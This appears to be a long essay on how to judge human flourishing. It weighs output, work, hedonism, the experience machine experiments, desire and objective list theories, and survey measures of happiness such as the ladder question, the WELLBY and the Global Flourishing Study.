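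Keynes's forecast was about right on income in Britain and the United States but badly wrong on working hours, since most full-time employees there still work at least 35 hours a week. Some would like to work less but can't. Others want things Keynes didn't expect, or compete for houses and status that can't become plentiful for everybody. Any of these reasons could explain his error without showing that output is good in itself.

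A stronger reply is that work can be valuable apart from what it produces. The political theorist Judith Shklar argued in *American Citizenship* (1991) that Americans treat earning a living as part of being a full member of society, so someone without work loses standing as well as pay. After the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, researchers found that the unemployed did less with their free time than before. They borrowed about half as many library books, even though the library had stopped charging.

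Losing a job also means losing income, so the effects of the two are hard to separate in Marienthal. Hussam, Kelley, Lane and colleagues (2022) separated them in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The researchers randomly assigned some refugees to paid work, gave others about the same amount of money without work, and gave a third group only a small fee for answering surveys. Paid work improved mental wellbeing much more than money alone did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. The refugees had little else to do and the law barred them from most jobs, so the effect may be smaller where people have other ways to be useful.

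This is good evidence against treating work only as a burden, but it doesn't support using output as the criterion. The refugees' work helped them although it produced very little, and a miserable job in a slaughterhouse may produce a lot. The benefits seem to come from having a purpose, a routine and other people's respect. A criterion could count these directly, including when people find them in raising children or running a football club.

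### Output without workers

In all these arguments, people produce most of the output. The economist Pascual Restrepo drops that assumption in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which models an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power grows, firms automate all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the supplementary work. Output then grows in line with computing power. Employers won't pay a worker more than the cost of doing the same work by computer, so wages approach that cost, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero.

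Suppose ten million workers each earn $40,000 a year, for a total of $400 billion, and machines earn their owners another $1 trillion. Labour's share of income is about 29%. If the machines' earnings grow to $100 trillion and wages stay the same, labour's share falls to 0.4%. GDP is then more than 70 times as high, but it would hardly change if everyone stopped working.

The workers in this example are no poorer than before, and Restrepo's model allows their wages to end up higher. But whether most people benefit from the extra output depends on who owns the machines or how governments share out the proceeds, and GDP is the same either way. His results describe what would follow if computers could do all this work and computing power kept growing, not when that will happen.

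Judging such a world by human capital would give the opposite result from judging it by GDP. Suppose everyone in it were healthy, had the best schooling the HCI+ recognises, and lived comfortably without a job on a share of what the machines produced. Health and education would contribute the maximum of 238 points, but employment would subtract about 29, because the formula treats every year out of work as a loss of skill. The total would be about 209, which is lower than Viet Nam's score today.

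## Happiness as what people feel

The people in that fully automated economy would score badly on human capital, but they might be very happy, and many people would say happiness matters more. Hedonists define happiness as the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience, whatever causes it.

Happiness is the strongest candidate so far, partly because it seems good in itself. You can explain why you want more money by saying what you would do with it, but wanting a migraine to stop needs little explanation. Happiness also matters to everyone. A 75-year-old with arthritis, a parent who looks after a disabled child, and Carrie Buck count for little on measures of intelligence or output. But each of them can suffer, and relieving their suffering adds to happiness even if it doesn't make them more useful to anyone.

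Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, bases the case for hedonism on an "experience requirement", the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what that being experiences. If your colleagues mock you behind your back and this never changes what you feel, by this principle they haven't harmed you.

### Measuring pleasure

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, listed seven dimensions for valuing a pleasure or pain in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). They are intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity (whether more of the same will follow), purity (whether the opposite will follow) and extent (how many people feel it).

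Suppose a night of drinking gives someone five hours of pleasure at an intensity of 4, with a 50% chance of an eight-hour hangover at −3. The expected total is 5 × 4 − 0.5 × 8 × 3 = 8. A two-hour walk that gives pleasure at an intensity of 3 totals 6, so the drinking scores slightly higher. Bentham didn't expect people to do this sum before every decision, and he gave no unit for intensity.

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth tried to define a measure of happiness. He imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that records how much pleasure a person feels at each moment. If we plot the readings against time, the person's happiness is the area under the curve. His unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that someone can notice.

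Without such a unit, the totals mean little. Three hours of reading at an intensity of 4 come to 12, which is more than one hour of dancing at 10. Someone who agrees that dancing is more intense, but rates it at 15, gets the opposite result. So besides ranking the intensities, we need to know how many times as intense one feeling is as another, and which feeling counts as zero.

Edgeworth's unit would settle this only if every barely noticeable step were an equal amount of pleasure. It also implies that people who can distinguish more shades of pleasure can feel more of it. Edgeworth accepted that people differ in their capacity for pleasure and thought this could justify giving some of them more. He suggested that men and aristocrats had the greater capacity. So even a criterion based on happiness can give some people less weight, depending on how we measure happiness.

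No one has built a hedonimeter, an instrument for measuring pleasure, and researchers mostly ask people how they feel. Hedonists can fairly reply that happiness could still be a real quantity, as temperature was before anyone had a thermometer. But physicists eventually found a scale for temperature that did not depend on anyone's choice of units for warmth, and it is unclear whether feelings have such a scale.

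### Mill's higher pleasures

Bentham thought that push-pin, a children's game, was as valuable as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. Critics called this a philosophy fit for pigs. John Stuart Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He counted one pleasure as higher than another if almost everyone who knew both well preferred it and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other. He expected such people to choose the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings, and concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied".

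Henry Sidgwick and later G. E. Moore objected that ranking pleasures by quality brings in a second standard. Suppose an hour of poetry and an hour of push-pin both register 5 on the hedonimeter, but Mill still ranks the poetry higher. Its pleasantness can't be the reason, since the two are equally pleasant. If the reason is that poetry exercises the mind, Mill is counting something other than pleasure. If he answers that poetry is really more pleasant, the hedonimeter should have registered more than 5, and the two hours differ in the quantity of pleasure.

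Mill's defenders can say that quality is itself something people feel. Enjoying a great novel feels different in kind from enjoying a hot bath, and perhaps intensity and duration don't capture everything that is good about how it feels. This keeps the theory about experience, but it requires Mill's judges to report which pleasure feels better, and they may instead be reporting which they admire more. Many people who know both poetry and television choose television after work. Mill explained such choices by saying that people had lost their capacity for the higher pleasure, which makes it very hard for any such choice to count as evidence against his view.

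An example from the philosopher Roger Crisp shows why Mill wanted more than Bentham's sum of pleasure. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77, or the life of an oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but will live as long as the soul likes. If each of Haydn's years contains a thousand times as much pleasure as one of the oyster's, the oyster's total equals Haydn's after 77,000 years and exceeds it after that. Anyone who would still choose Haydn's life has to reject the simple sum, and probably has to say what else is good about his life.

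### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you don't know that you are in a machine. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. The argument runs roughly as follows:

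1. If hedonism is true, nothing makes your life better for you except how it feels from the inside.
2. Life in the machine would feel better than the life you would otherwise have.
3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine would be better for you.
4. Most people, thinking only of their own good, judge that it would not be better.
5. The best explanation of this judgement is that something besides experience is good for people, such as really doing things or having real friends.
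6. So hedonism is probably false.

*The Experience Machine*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that the argument fails if it tries to prove its conclusion from what most people want, since most people could be wrong about what is good for them. The fifth step therefore appeals to the best explanation. Philosophers long treated the argument as decisive anyway. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) lists more than two dozen who stated or implied that the argument refutes hedonism or every theory that bases welfare on experience alone.

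### What people choose

Weijers gave Nozick's experience machine scenario to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 84% preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that Nozick had ruled out, such as fear that it would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, which is a moral reason to stay outside and doesn't show that life outside is better for them.

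Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were simply attached to the life they already had. *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) reversed the scenario by asking undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in a machine, and to decide whether to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when they were given no details about it. The share was 13% when real life meant a maximum-security prison and 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people cared only about contact with reality, it shouldn't matter which life they started in.

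He had only about 24 students in each group, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one person. He also never gave them Nozick's original version, so any comparison with the 84% is between different groups of students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the 13% as showing how far support for reality falls when people start inside the machine. The 54% is the fairer comparison, because the 13% comes from the prison case, and someone can value reality a great deal without preferring a real life in prison.

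De Brigard's result seems repeatable. Cova, Strickland and colleagues had 20 research teams rerun 40 studies, and *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* lists his among the successful replications. How to interpret his result is less settled. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that someone who unplugs loses everyone they know, so reluctance to unplug may be a sensible wish to keep what they value rather than a bias towards the status quo.

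Weijers tried to remove status quo bias in both directions. He described a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. About 55% of the students thought the machine would be better for Boris, compared with the 16% who would enter Nozick's machine themselves. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019), a later set of conference slides, breaks this gap of roughly 40 points into three steps. Cleaning up the scenario added 16 points, and asking about a stranger added 12. Dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality, the step aimed most directly at status quo bias, added another 12, less than a third of the change.

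Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that the Boris result gives hedonism little support. People may value both pleasure and reality, and choose the machine for Boris because it offers so much more pleasure. Rowland therefore told 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them (90%) chose reality. Participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a serious mistake. But Rowland had also asked everyone to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

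A better criticism is that Boris did not have to give up anything for reality in this version. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it when it requires no sacrifice. The experiment is good evidence that most people think reality matters somewhat, but it provides little evidence of how much.

Weijers's newer work suggests that people value reality largely for the other people in it. In a cleaned-up version of Nozick's scenario, 42% of 140 Americans accepted the machine. When the scenario added that all their family and friends were already in machines of their own, 68% of a separate group of 101 accepted. He concludes that reality matters less than relationships. But the machine offered experiences of the same family and friends in both cases. If real company made the difference, these people were valuing something other than how company feels,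 which is also a problem for hedonists.

Whether people accept artificial pleasure also depends on how they would get it. When Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, replaced the machine with a pill, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill makes people feel wonderful but leaves their view of the world intact, so people probably reject the machine partly because they don't want to lose touch with the world.

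These experiments seriously weaken Nozick's fourth step, because the near-unanimous refusal that philosophers used to cite depends heavily on how the question is asked. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still attributes the refusal to psychological factors such as status quo bias and risk aversion. However, hedonism implies that everyone should choose the machine for Boris, and about 45% did not. Nobody has found a version in which people consistently choose as if only experience mattered.

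### How hedonists explain the intuition

Hedonists can accept that people have this intuition but deny that it is reliable. One explanation is that people want the truth because it usually makes them happier. Someone with a false map gets lost, and someone whose partner is lying to them usually suffers eventually. People who are in the habit of caring about the truth for its own sake probably do better than people who work out each time whether it will benefit them. People with that habit would still care about the truth in an imaginary case where it did them no good.

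This is plausible, and it weakens the fifth step of Nozick's argument, because people would dislike the machine whether or not hedonism were true. But a similar explanation applies to pleasure, which probably evolved because it led animals to food and mates. If a useful origin discredits the value people place on truth, it should also discredit the value they place on pleasure. The hedonist's best answer is that we don't need to trust an intuition about pleasure, since anyone in pain can tell directly that it is bad. I think most of the dispute depends on this point. Direct experience may show that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but it can't show that nothing else is good.

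Matthew Silverstein defends hedonism differently, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this assumes people are motivated only by pleasure, and that their refusal to enter the machine is evidence against that assumption.

### Drugged contentment and cheap bliss

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the government tries to make people as happy as possible. It grows them in bottles for one of five castes and conditions them to like their caste's work. If they still feel unhappy, they take soma, a drug with no hangover. The authorities have given up serious art, most science and lasting love because these disturb people. An outsider who grew up reading Shakespeare demands the right to be unhappy, and most readers sympathise with him.

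A hedonist can fairly object that the citizens aren't very happy. One main character is lonely and resentful, and the police have to spray soma vapour to stop a riot. Readers are also reacting to the castes and the conditioning, which would probably cause misery in the real world. To test hedonism properly, we have to change the story so that everyone takes the drug freely, it never fails, and people feel better than anyone does now. A hedonist must then say that this world is better than ours, even if nobody in it ever learns anything or loves anyone. Many people will disagree, and the example doesn't depend on any technology more exotic than a drug.

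The more extreme case involves beings designed only to feel pleasure. Suppose a future civilisation has a million units of energy. Lives full of friendship and discovery yield 3.0 units of pleasure per unit of energy, and simple, unchanging bliss yields 3.1.

- All the energy spent on rich lives: 3,000,000 units of pleasure
- Half spent on each: 3,050,000
- All spent on bliss: 3,100,000

The last option gives the highest total, so a hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible must choose it, giving up every friendship and every discovery for a gain of about 3%. Variety would be worth keeping only if it prevented boredom, and the designers could leave boredom out.

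K. Inglis tested something close to this in a 2021 study at a Chinese university. She described a world in which every sentient being is attached to a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual reality. Only 5.3% of participants thought this was a good future that we should want to reach. Some may have pictured the high as boring or squalid, although by definition it is neither. Asking about everyone at once may also raise moral objections unrelated to how well those beings' lives go for them. But everyone's future is the right thing to ask about when defining a criterion of success for humanity.

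Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that either a narrow or a broad view of welfare could be mistaken. If welfare includes knowledge and friendship, a future full of "happiness machines" has lost nearly everything of value. If only experience matters, a future of rich human lives wastes resources that could have supported far more happiness. They think theories of welfare have fairly similar practical implications today, because money, education and health help people on all of them, but that a civilisation able to design new kinds of beings would have to choose between the theories.

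### Adapting to deprivation

Two worlds can be equally happy even if people in one have far less. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that people in lasting poverty or subjection often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they can't have, because constant disappointment would be unbearable. If so, a measure of happiness will understate how badly off they are.

One of Sen's examples is a survey that Indian health researchers carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, who were often the most neglected members of a household. Sen thought the widows had come to regard poor health as normal.

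This is evidence about how people describe their health, and the widows may have felt just as much pain as the widowers. If they did, the survey failed to measure their pain, which is not an objection to hedonism. Sen's argument counts against hedonism only where people's feelings have adapted, and not just their answers.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster examines how people's wants adapt to what they can get. The title refers to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. People form what Elster calls *adaptive preferences* when they stop wanting something because it is out of reach, without choosing to and usually without noticing. He distinguishes this from deliberately training yourself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. Elster asks why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if the limits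 it imposes have shaped those wants.

Suppose people in two countries feel equally happy, but in one country women are not allowed to go to school and no longer want to. A hedonist has to rank the two countries as equal. Worse, if lowering women's expectations costs less than building schools, a government that cares only about happiness should lower their expectations.

A hedonist can answer that people rarely adapt completely. Women who can't read or earn money are less able to leave violent husbands or get treatment for their children, so in practice the country with schools will be happier. This is probably true, and it makes happiness a better guide than Sen's examples might suggest, but the answer fails if people have adapted completely.

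The critics also have difficulty with what disabled people report. Many people who become disabled say, after a while, that their lives go nearly as well as before. It would be arrogant not to believe them, but if we dismiss the contentment of the women without schools as mere adaptation, it isn't obvious why we should. Elster's distinction helps a little, since some disabled people have found new things to value rather than just giving up on old ones, but the two can look very similar from the outside.

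### Getting what one wants

Desire theory avoids some of these problems. Most people want real friends, so a machine that gives them imaginary ones doesn't give them what they want. But a few people do want to plug in, and desire theory implies that they would be better off in the machine.

Engineered desires cause more trouble for the view that welfare is the total of satisfied desires. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that someone makes you addicted to a drug. You wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you can satisfy at once because you have a lifetime's supply. The drug gives no pleasure, and you feel no pain as long as you take it. On this view, the addiction has greatly improved your life.

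Parfit suggests counting only *global* desires, meaning desires about how your life as a whole should go. This deals with the drug, because most people would rather not become addicts, however reliable the supply. But it relies on the desires you had beforehand, and people who don't exist yet have none. A civilisation that designed its descendants to want nothing except that grass should be green could satisfy all their desires with almost no effort. Desire theory therefore does badly in extreme cases as a criterion for all of humanity.

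Ill-informed desires are easier to deal with. If you want to drink from a glass because you think it contains gin, but it contains petrol, drinking it won't benefit you. Many desire theorists therefore count only what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. But John Rawls described a man who knows all the facts, is capable of much else, and wants only to count blades of grass on lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for him. Others exclude such desires, which requires a standard for what is worth wanting, or exclude desires formed under oppression, which requires a standard for how freely people must form their wants. Desire alone can't provide either standard.

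### Several goods

Objective list theory supplies such a standard directly. If knowledge, friendship and freedom are good for people whether or not they want them, then the world of soma, the happiness machines and the country without schools for women each lack at least one of these goods.

The view that some things are good for people whether or not they care about them implies that friendship is good for a hermit who has tried it and doesn't care for it. Many philosophers instead accept a "resonance constraint", which is roughly that nothing can be good for you if it wouldn't appeal to you at all. Bramble notes that critics use this constraint against hedonism too, since people may not care about some of their pleasures. One response is that the only thing good for a person is enjoying good things, so neither pleasure in something worthless nor unwanted knowledge counts.

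Objective list theory, though, lacks the main attraction of happiness as a single measure of human success. If the list has two or more goods, one world can have more friendship and another more knowledge, and the list alone doesn't determine which is better. The theory could still provide a single criterion, but it would need a rule for weighing the goods against each other.

Most philosophers seem to reject the view that welfare depends only on what people feel. About 1,800 philosophers answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Of those who took the question on welfare, about 53% accepted or leaned towards objective list theory, 19% favoured desire theory, and 13% favoured hedonism or a similar view. About 77% said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13% said they would.

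These figures carry some weight, but philosophers seem to be no better than other people at following the rules of the thought experiment. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had rejected part of the scenario or added something to it, compared with 39% of other people. Philosophers' textbooks have also taught for decades that the machine refutes hedonism. People who reject hedonism can still think happiness is important, since nearly every objective list includes it.

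## Happiness as surveys report it

No one has built an instrument that measures happiness directly, so researchers ask people how happy they are. Gallup, the polling company, has done this in most of the world's countries for about twenty years, and some governments now use such answers to help decide how to spend money. But the questions differ, and not all of them measure happiness as hedonists define it.

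### Three kinds of question

- *The ladder.* Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder on which 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 is the worst, and to say where they stand.
- *Life satisfaction.* Britain's Office for National Statistics asks "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", where 0 means "not at all" and 10 means "completely".
- *Momentary feeling.* Gallup also asks whether people felt enjoyment, worry and other emotions during a lot of the previous day. A few researchers send questions to people's phones at random moments, which is the nearest thing so far to Edgeworth's instrument.

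These questions can rank countries very differently. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the latest World Happiness Report, ranks 147 countries by their average ladder scores for 2023–2025. Finland comes first with 7.76 and Afghanistan last with 1.45. Eight of the top ten countries are in Western Europe, and one, Costa Rica, is in Latin America. But in the chapter's ranking by positive emotions, six of the top ten are in Latin America and only one is in Western Europe.

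Income is one reason for the difference. With health, social support and three other factors held fixed, doubling a country's income per person is associated with a ladder score about 0.2 points higher. In the same data, income has no significant link with positive emotions, although having someone to count on predicts both positive emotions and the ladder score.

Helliwell and colleagues prefer the ladder because its results are more stable and depend more on the circumstances of a whole life than on the events of one day, which makes it better for comparing countries. But if only feelings matter, as hedonists think, the famous country ranking based on the ladder isn't a ranking of happiness. The emotion questions aren't ideal for hedonists either, because "yes" covers anything from mild enjoyment to bliss.

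Surveys can miss differences among happy people, and this misled researchers about income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans with higher incomes rated their lives higher on a ladder scale, but that their daily emotions stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth questioned 33,391 employed Americans on their phones and found no plateau. He and Kahneman reanalysed the data in 2023 and found a plateau only among the least happy fifth or so, at about $100,000. Most people in the 2010 study's survey had already given the most favourable answers, so it couldn't show that happiness kept rising with income.

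Small changes to a survey can also greatly affect people's answers. Deaton found that when Gallup asked Americans about politics just before the ladder question, their average answer fell by more than half a point.

### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had become no happier since the 1940s despite becoming much richer. This is now called the Easterlin paradox. About 30% of Americans called themselves "very happy" in both 1972 and 2018, although income per person more than doubled between those years.

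Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in 2008. With data from many more countries, they found that people in richer countries were more satisfied, and that satisfaction tended to rise as economies grew. Japan had been a leading example of growth without rising happiness, but its survey questions had changed several times. During the boom, satisfaction rose in the periods when the wording stayed the same. They accepted that the United States was an exception.

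Easterlin replied that comparisons over short periods mix the effects of long-run growth with those of recovery from recessions. In 2010 he and his colleagues compared 37 countries over an average of 22 years and found that happiness had not risen faster where the economy had grown faster. He later cited China, where income per person grew at least fourfold between 1990 and 2010 without a lasting rise in life satisfaction.

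Both sides can find support in the latest figures. Helliwell and colleagues report that 21 countries have gained a point or more on the ladder since 2006–2010. Most are in Central and Eastern Europe, where incomes have grown quickly, and the 21 now include China. But scores fell significantly in 15 Western industrial countries and rose significantly in only four, although most of these countries are richer than they were.

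The dispute is hard to settle partly because the expected effect is so small. If doubling income adds 0.2 points, a country whose income per person grows by 2% a year will take 35 years to gain 0.2 points, which is about 0.006 points a year. Asking about politics first changed the survey results by roughly a hundred times that annual gain. Growth may add more than 0.2 points if it also improves health, but even then a change in the survey could easily hide the gain.

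### Why scores might not rise

If scores really do stay flat while incomes rise, one explanation is adaptation, in which people get used to a higher income and feel no better for it. The usual evidence is a 1978 study of 22 Illinois lottery winners, who were not significantly happier than other people. That sample is tiny, and a much larger 2020 study of Swedish lottery players found that big winners were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, though the effect on their day-to-day happiness was much smaller. So people seem to adapt to money less completely than the early study suggested.

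Another explanation is that people judge their income by what others earn. If so, raising everyone's income would leave their satisfaction unchanged. Norway provided a good test in 2001, when its tax records became easy to search online and people could look up their neighbours' incomes. Ricardo Perez-Truglia found that the gap in life satisfaction between richer and poorer Norwegians then widened by 21%. This shows that comparison affects life satisfaction, but not that it cancels all the benefits of economic growth.

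The remaining explanation is that people's lives improve but they change how they use the scale. Suppose we could measure how good a life is on some fixed scale, and that people answer the ladder question by this formula:

score = 10 × (life − worst imaginable) ÷ (best imaginable − worst imaginable)

Suppose a woman's life is worth 60 and she can imagine lives worth between 0 and 80. She answers 7.5. Her granddaughter's life is worth 90, but she can imagine lives worth between 0 and 120, so she also answers 7.5. The ladder shows no progress, although the granddaughter's life is 50% better.

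Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik looked for this effect in old American surveys that asked people to rate both their present and past lives. After correcting for changes in how people used the scale, they concluded that Americans' wellbeing had risen substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. But their method relies on memory, and they had earlier found that people who are happy now tend to exaggerate how much their lives have improved.

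Flat scores don't show whether people adapt completely or only change how they use the scale. If they adapt completely, growth has done little for how they feel. If they only use the scale differently, growth may have done them a lot of good that the surveys can't detect.

### When averages can rank two groups

Averages might still mislead even if everybody used the scale in the same way. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) make this argument about surveys that offer a few ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". These surveys don't measure how far apart the answers are.

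Suppose everyone in group A gives the middle answer, while half of group B give the bottom answer and half the top. Which group counts as happier then depends on the numbers a researcher assigns to the answers.

| Values of the three answers | Average of A | Average of B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 0, 1, 5 | 1 | 2.5 | B |
| 0, 4, 5 | 4 | 2.5 | A |

Each set of values keeps the answers in the right order, so the survey can't show which is correct.

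People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are. If 40% of one country and 30% of another say they are "very happy", the second could still be happier on average, because its 30% might be ecstatic. Timothy Bond, who teaches at Purdue University, says surveys can't measure such differences in intensity (Purdue University, 2019).

Researchers often fill the gap by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Suppose the average is 1.0 in group C and 0.8 in group D, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.5. Group C has the higher average. But each person's happiness could equally be *e* raised to the power of their number on that curve, which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. The averages are then e^(1.0 + 1.0² ÷ 2) = 4.5 for C and e^(0.8 + 1.5² ÷ 2) = 6.9 for D, so group D has the higher average. The ranking is safe from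 this kind of reversal only if both groups have exactly the same standard deviation.

In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*, Bond and Lang (2018) rechecked nine well-known findings, including the Easterlin paradox, comparisons between countries, and the effects of marriage, children and disability. None of them followed from the survey answers without some assumption about how happiness is distributed.

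### Replies to Bond and Lang

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik accept that such reversals are possible in principle but think most of them are implausible. They offer a simple test for whether changing the values of the answers can reverse a result. If one group has more people at or above every point on the scale, it comes out ahead whatever the values. In the example above, neither group does. Group A has more people who give at least the middle answer (100% against 50%), but group B has more who give the top one (50% against none), so the result depends on the values.

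Kaiser and Vendrik applied this test to German survey data and found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the personal characteristics they examined. Where a reversal was possible, it usually required people to use the scale very unevenly. They argue from earlier research that people probably treat the steps as roughly equal. For example, when people rate their own height on a scale without units, their answers rise almost in a straight line with their measured height. Feelings may work differently, since nobody can measure them directly, but the height results make very uneven use of the scale less likely.

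This deals well with the problem of assigning values, but only partly with the problem of differences among people who give the same answer. Other researchers avoid both problems by comparing medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change which person is in the middle. But the median is a poor measure of how well a population is doing, because the most miserable 40% could become far more miserable without changing it.

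Kaiser and Vendrik's reply also does little to solve the problem of people using the same scale differently. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 by giving about 3,350 online workers "calibration questions", which involved pictures or descriptions of imaginary people and were designed to have the same right answer for everyone. The workers still gave different ratings, and some of the differences were correlated with characteristics such as age and education. Correcting for the differences in scale use changed some standard findings about wellbeing but left others much the same.

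In another paper, Benjamin and other colleagues asked people what they had thought about when answering questions about happiness and life satisfaction. Most gave the greatest weight to themselves and the present, but they also considered their families, their past and their future. If a mother's answer partly reflects her son's happiness, and her son answers too, adding their scores counts some of his happiness twice.

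### The WELLBY

The British economist Richard Layard thinks wellbeing should be the single overarching criterion for government policy, and argues that governments should fund whatever raises it most per pound. The unit for measuring this is the WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year), a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure is the government's existing value for a year in full health, divided by the number of points of life satisfaction it assumed such a year was worth. The upper figure comes from research on what people would pay to be more satisfied with their lives. If a scheme raises each participant's satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit per participant is 0.2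 × £13,000 × 2 = £5,200, before the usual discounting of later benefits.

Valuing harm in WELLBYs can give quite different answers from asking people what they would pay to avoid it. HM Treasury puts the harm of a sewer flooding the inside of a home at about £145,000 using WELLBYs, compared with about £102,000 from surveys of what customers would pay to reduce the risk. The Treasury suggests the WELLBY figure may be higher because it comes from people who had been flooded.

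Researchers can also use WELLBYs to compare charities that do unrelated work. Happier Lives Institute's *Giving to others* (2025) estimates that a $1,000 donation produces 108.3 WELLBYs at Pure Earth, which works to reduce lead poisoning, and 40.4 at StrongMinds, which treats depression with group therapy in Africa. That is about $9 per WELLBY for Pure Earth and $25 for StrongMinds. The two estimates need different kinds of evidence, because researchers can question people before and after therapy, while much of the harm from lead poisoning appears only decades later.

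Both figures are tiny next to the Treasury's £13,000, which is what Britain is prepared to pay to improve its own residents' lives. A year of satisfaction isn't worth over a thousand times more to a British person than to a Ugandan.

The WELLBY remains part of official British guidance. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's manual for judging spending proposals, defines the unit and refers officials to the wellbeing guidance for its value, but warns that no single summary figure is enough to judge a proposal. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the wellbeing guidance would be updated, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 document and offered only a meeting with a minister, according to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

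The calculation depends on assumptions that Bond and Lang question. The Treasury acknowledges that such studies usually treat a rise from 3 to 4 as equal to a rise from 7 to 8, and one point as the same amount of wellbeing for everybody. Using WELLBYs to cover the length of life as well requires choosing the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Some researchers put this at about 2. If we treat the ladder as a measure of satisfaction, that implies the average Afghan's life has negative value, which most Afghans would probably dispute.

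### The Global Flourishing Study

The Global Flourishing Study, a newer survey led by Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard and Byron Johnson at Baylor University, measures much more than satisfaction. Its first main results, published in April 2025, cover more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, counting Hong Kong. The researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years.

The main index uses twelve questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Two concern happiness and life satisfaction, and the others cover physical and mental health, meaning and purpose, character, close relationships, and financial security. For example, people rate how well they understand their purpose in life and how often they worry about paying for food or housing.

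Indonesia came first and Japan last, though Japan is several times richer per person. Mexico and the Philippines also did well. Across the 22 countries, richer populations tended to rate their lives more highly but reported less meaning. The additional questions reverse the two countries' order on Gallup's ladder, where Japan ranks 61st with 6.13 and Indonesia 87th with 5.62.

Indonesians may have closer relationships and a stronger sense of purpose than people in Japan. But people in Japan also tend to avoid the ends of rating scales. Helliwell and colleagues think cultural differences in reporting may help explain why East Asian ladder scores are slightly lower than their model predicts. Asking more questions doesn't solve this if people answer them all just as cautiously. The index also has to weight each question, and different weights could change the ranking.

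Because the study follows the same people over time, its later results should be more informative than its first ranking. If someone's sense of purpose falls after they lose a job, a national habit of giving cautious answers is unlikely to explain the drop.

### What the scores can support

Survey happiness is still a useful indicator, because people's answers predict what they do. In 2022 Kaiser and Andrew Oswald analysed data on about 700,000 people in Germany, Britain and Australia. The less satisfied people were with their job, home or partner, the more likely they were to leave it later, and the relationship was close to linear.

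The surveys are most convincing when they show a large change in one population over a fairly short time. Afghanistan's average score has fallen by almost 2.7 points since the 2013 edition of the World Happiness Report, and no reasonable assumption about how Afghans use the scale would make that an improvement. Small differences between countries are much less reliable. Jamaica ranks 49th on the ladder, but its true position could be anywhere from 30th to 73rd, and that range doesn't account for differences in how people use the scale.

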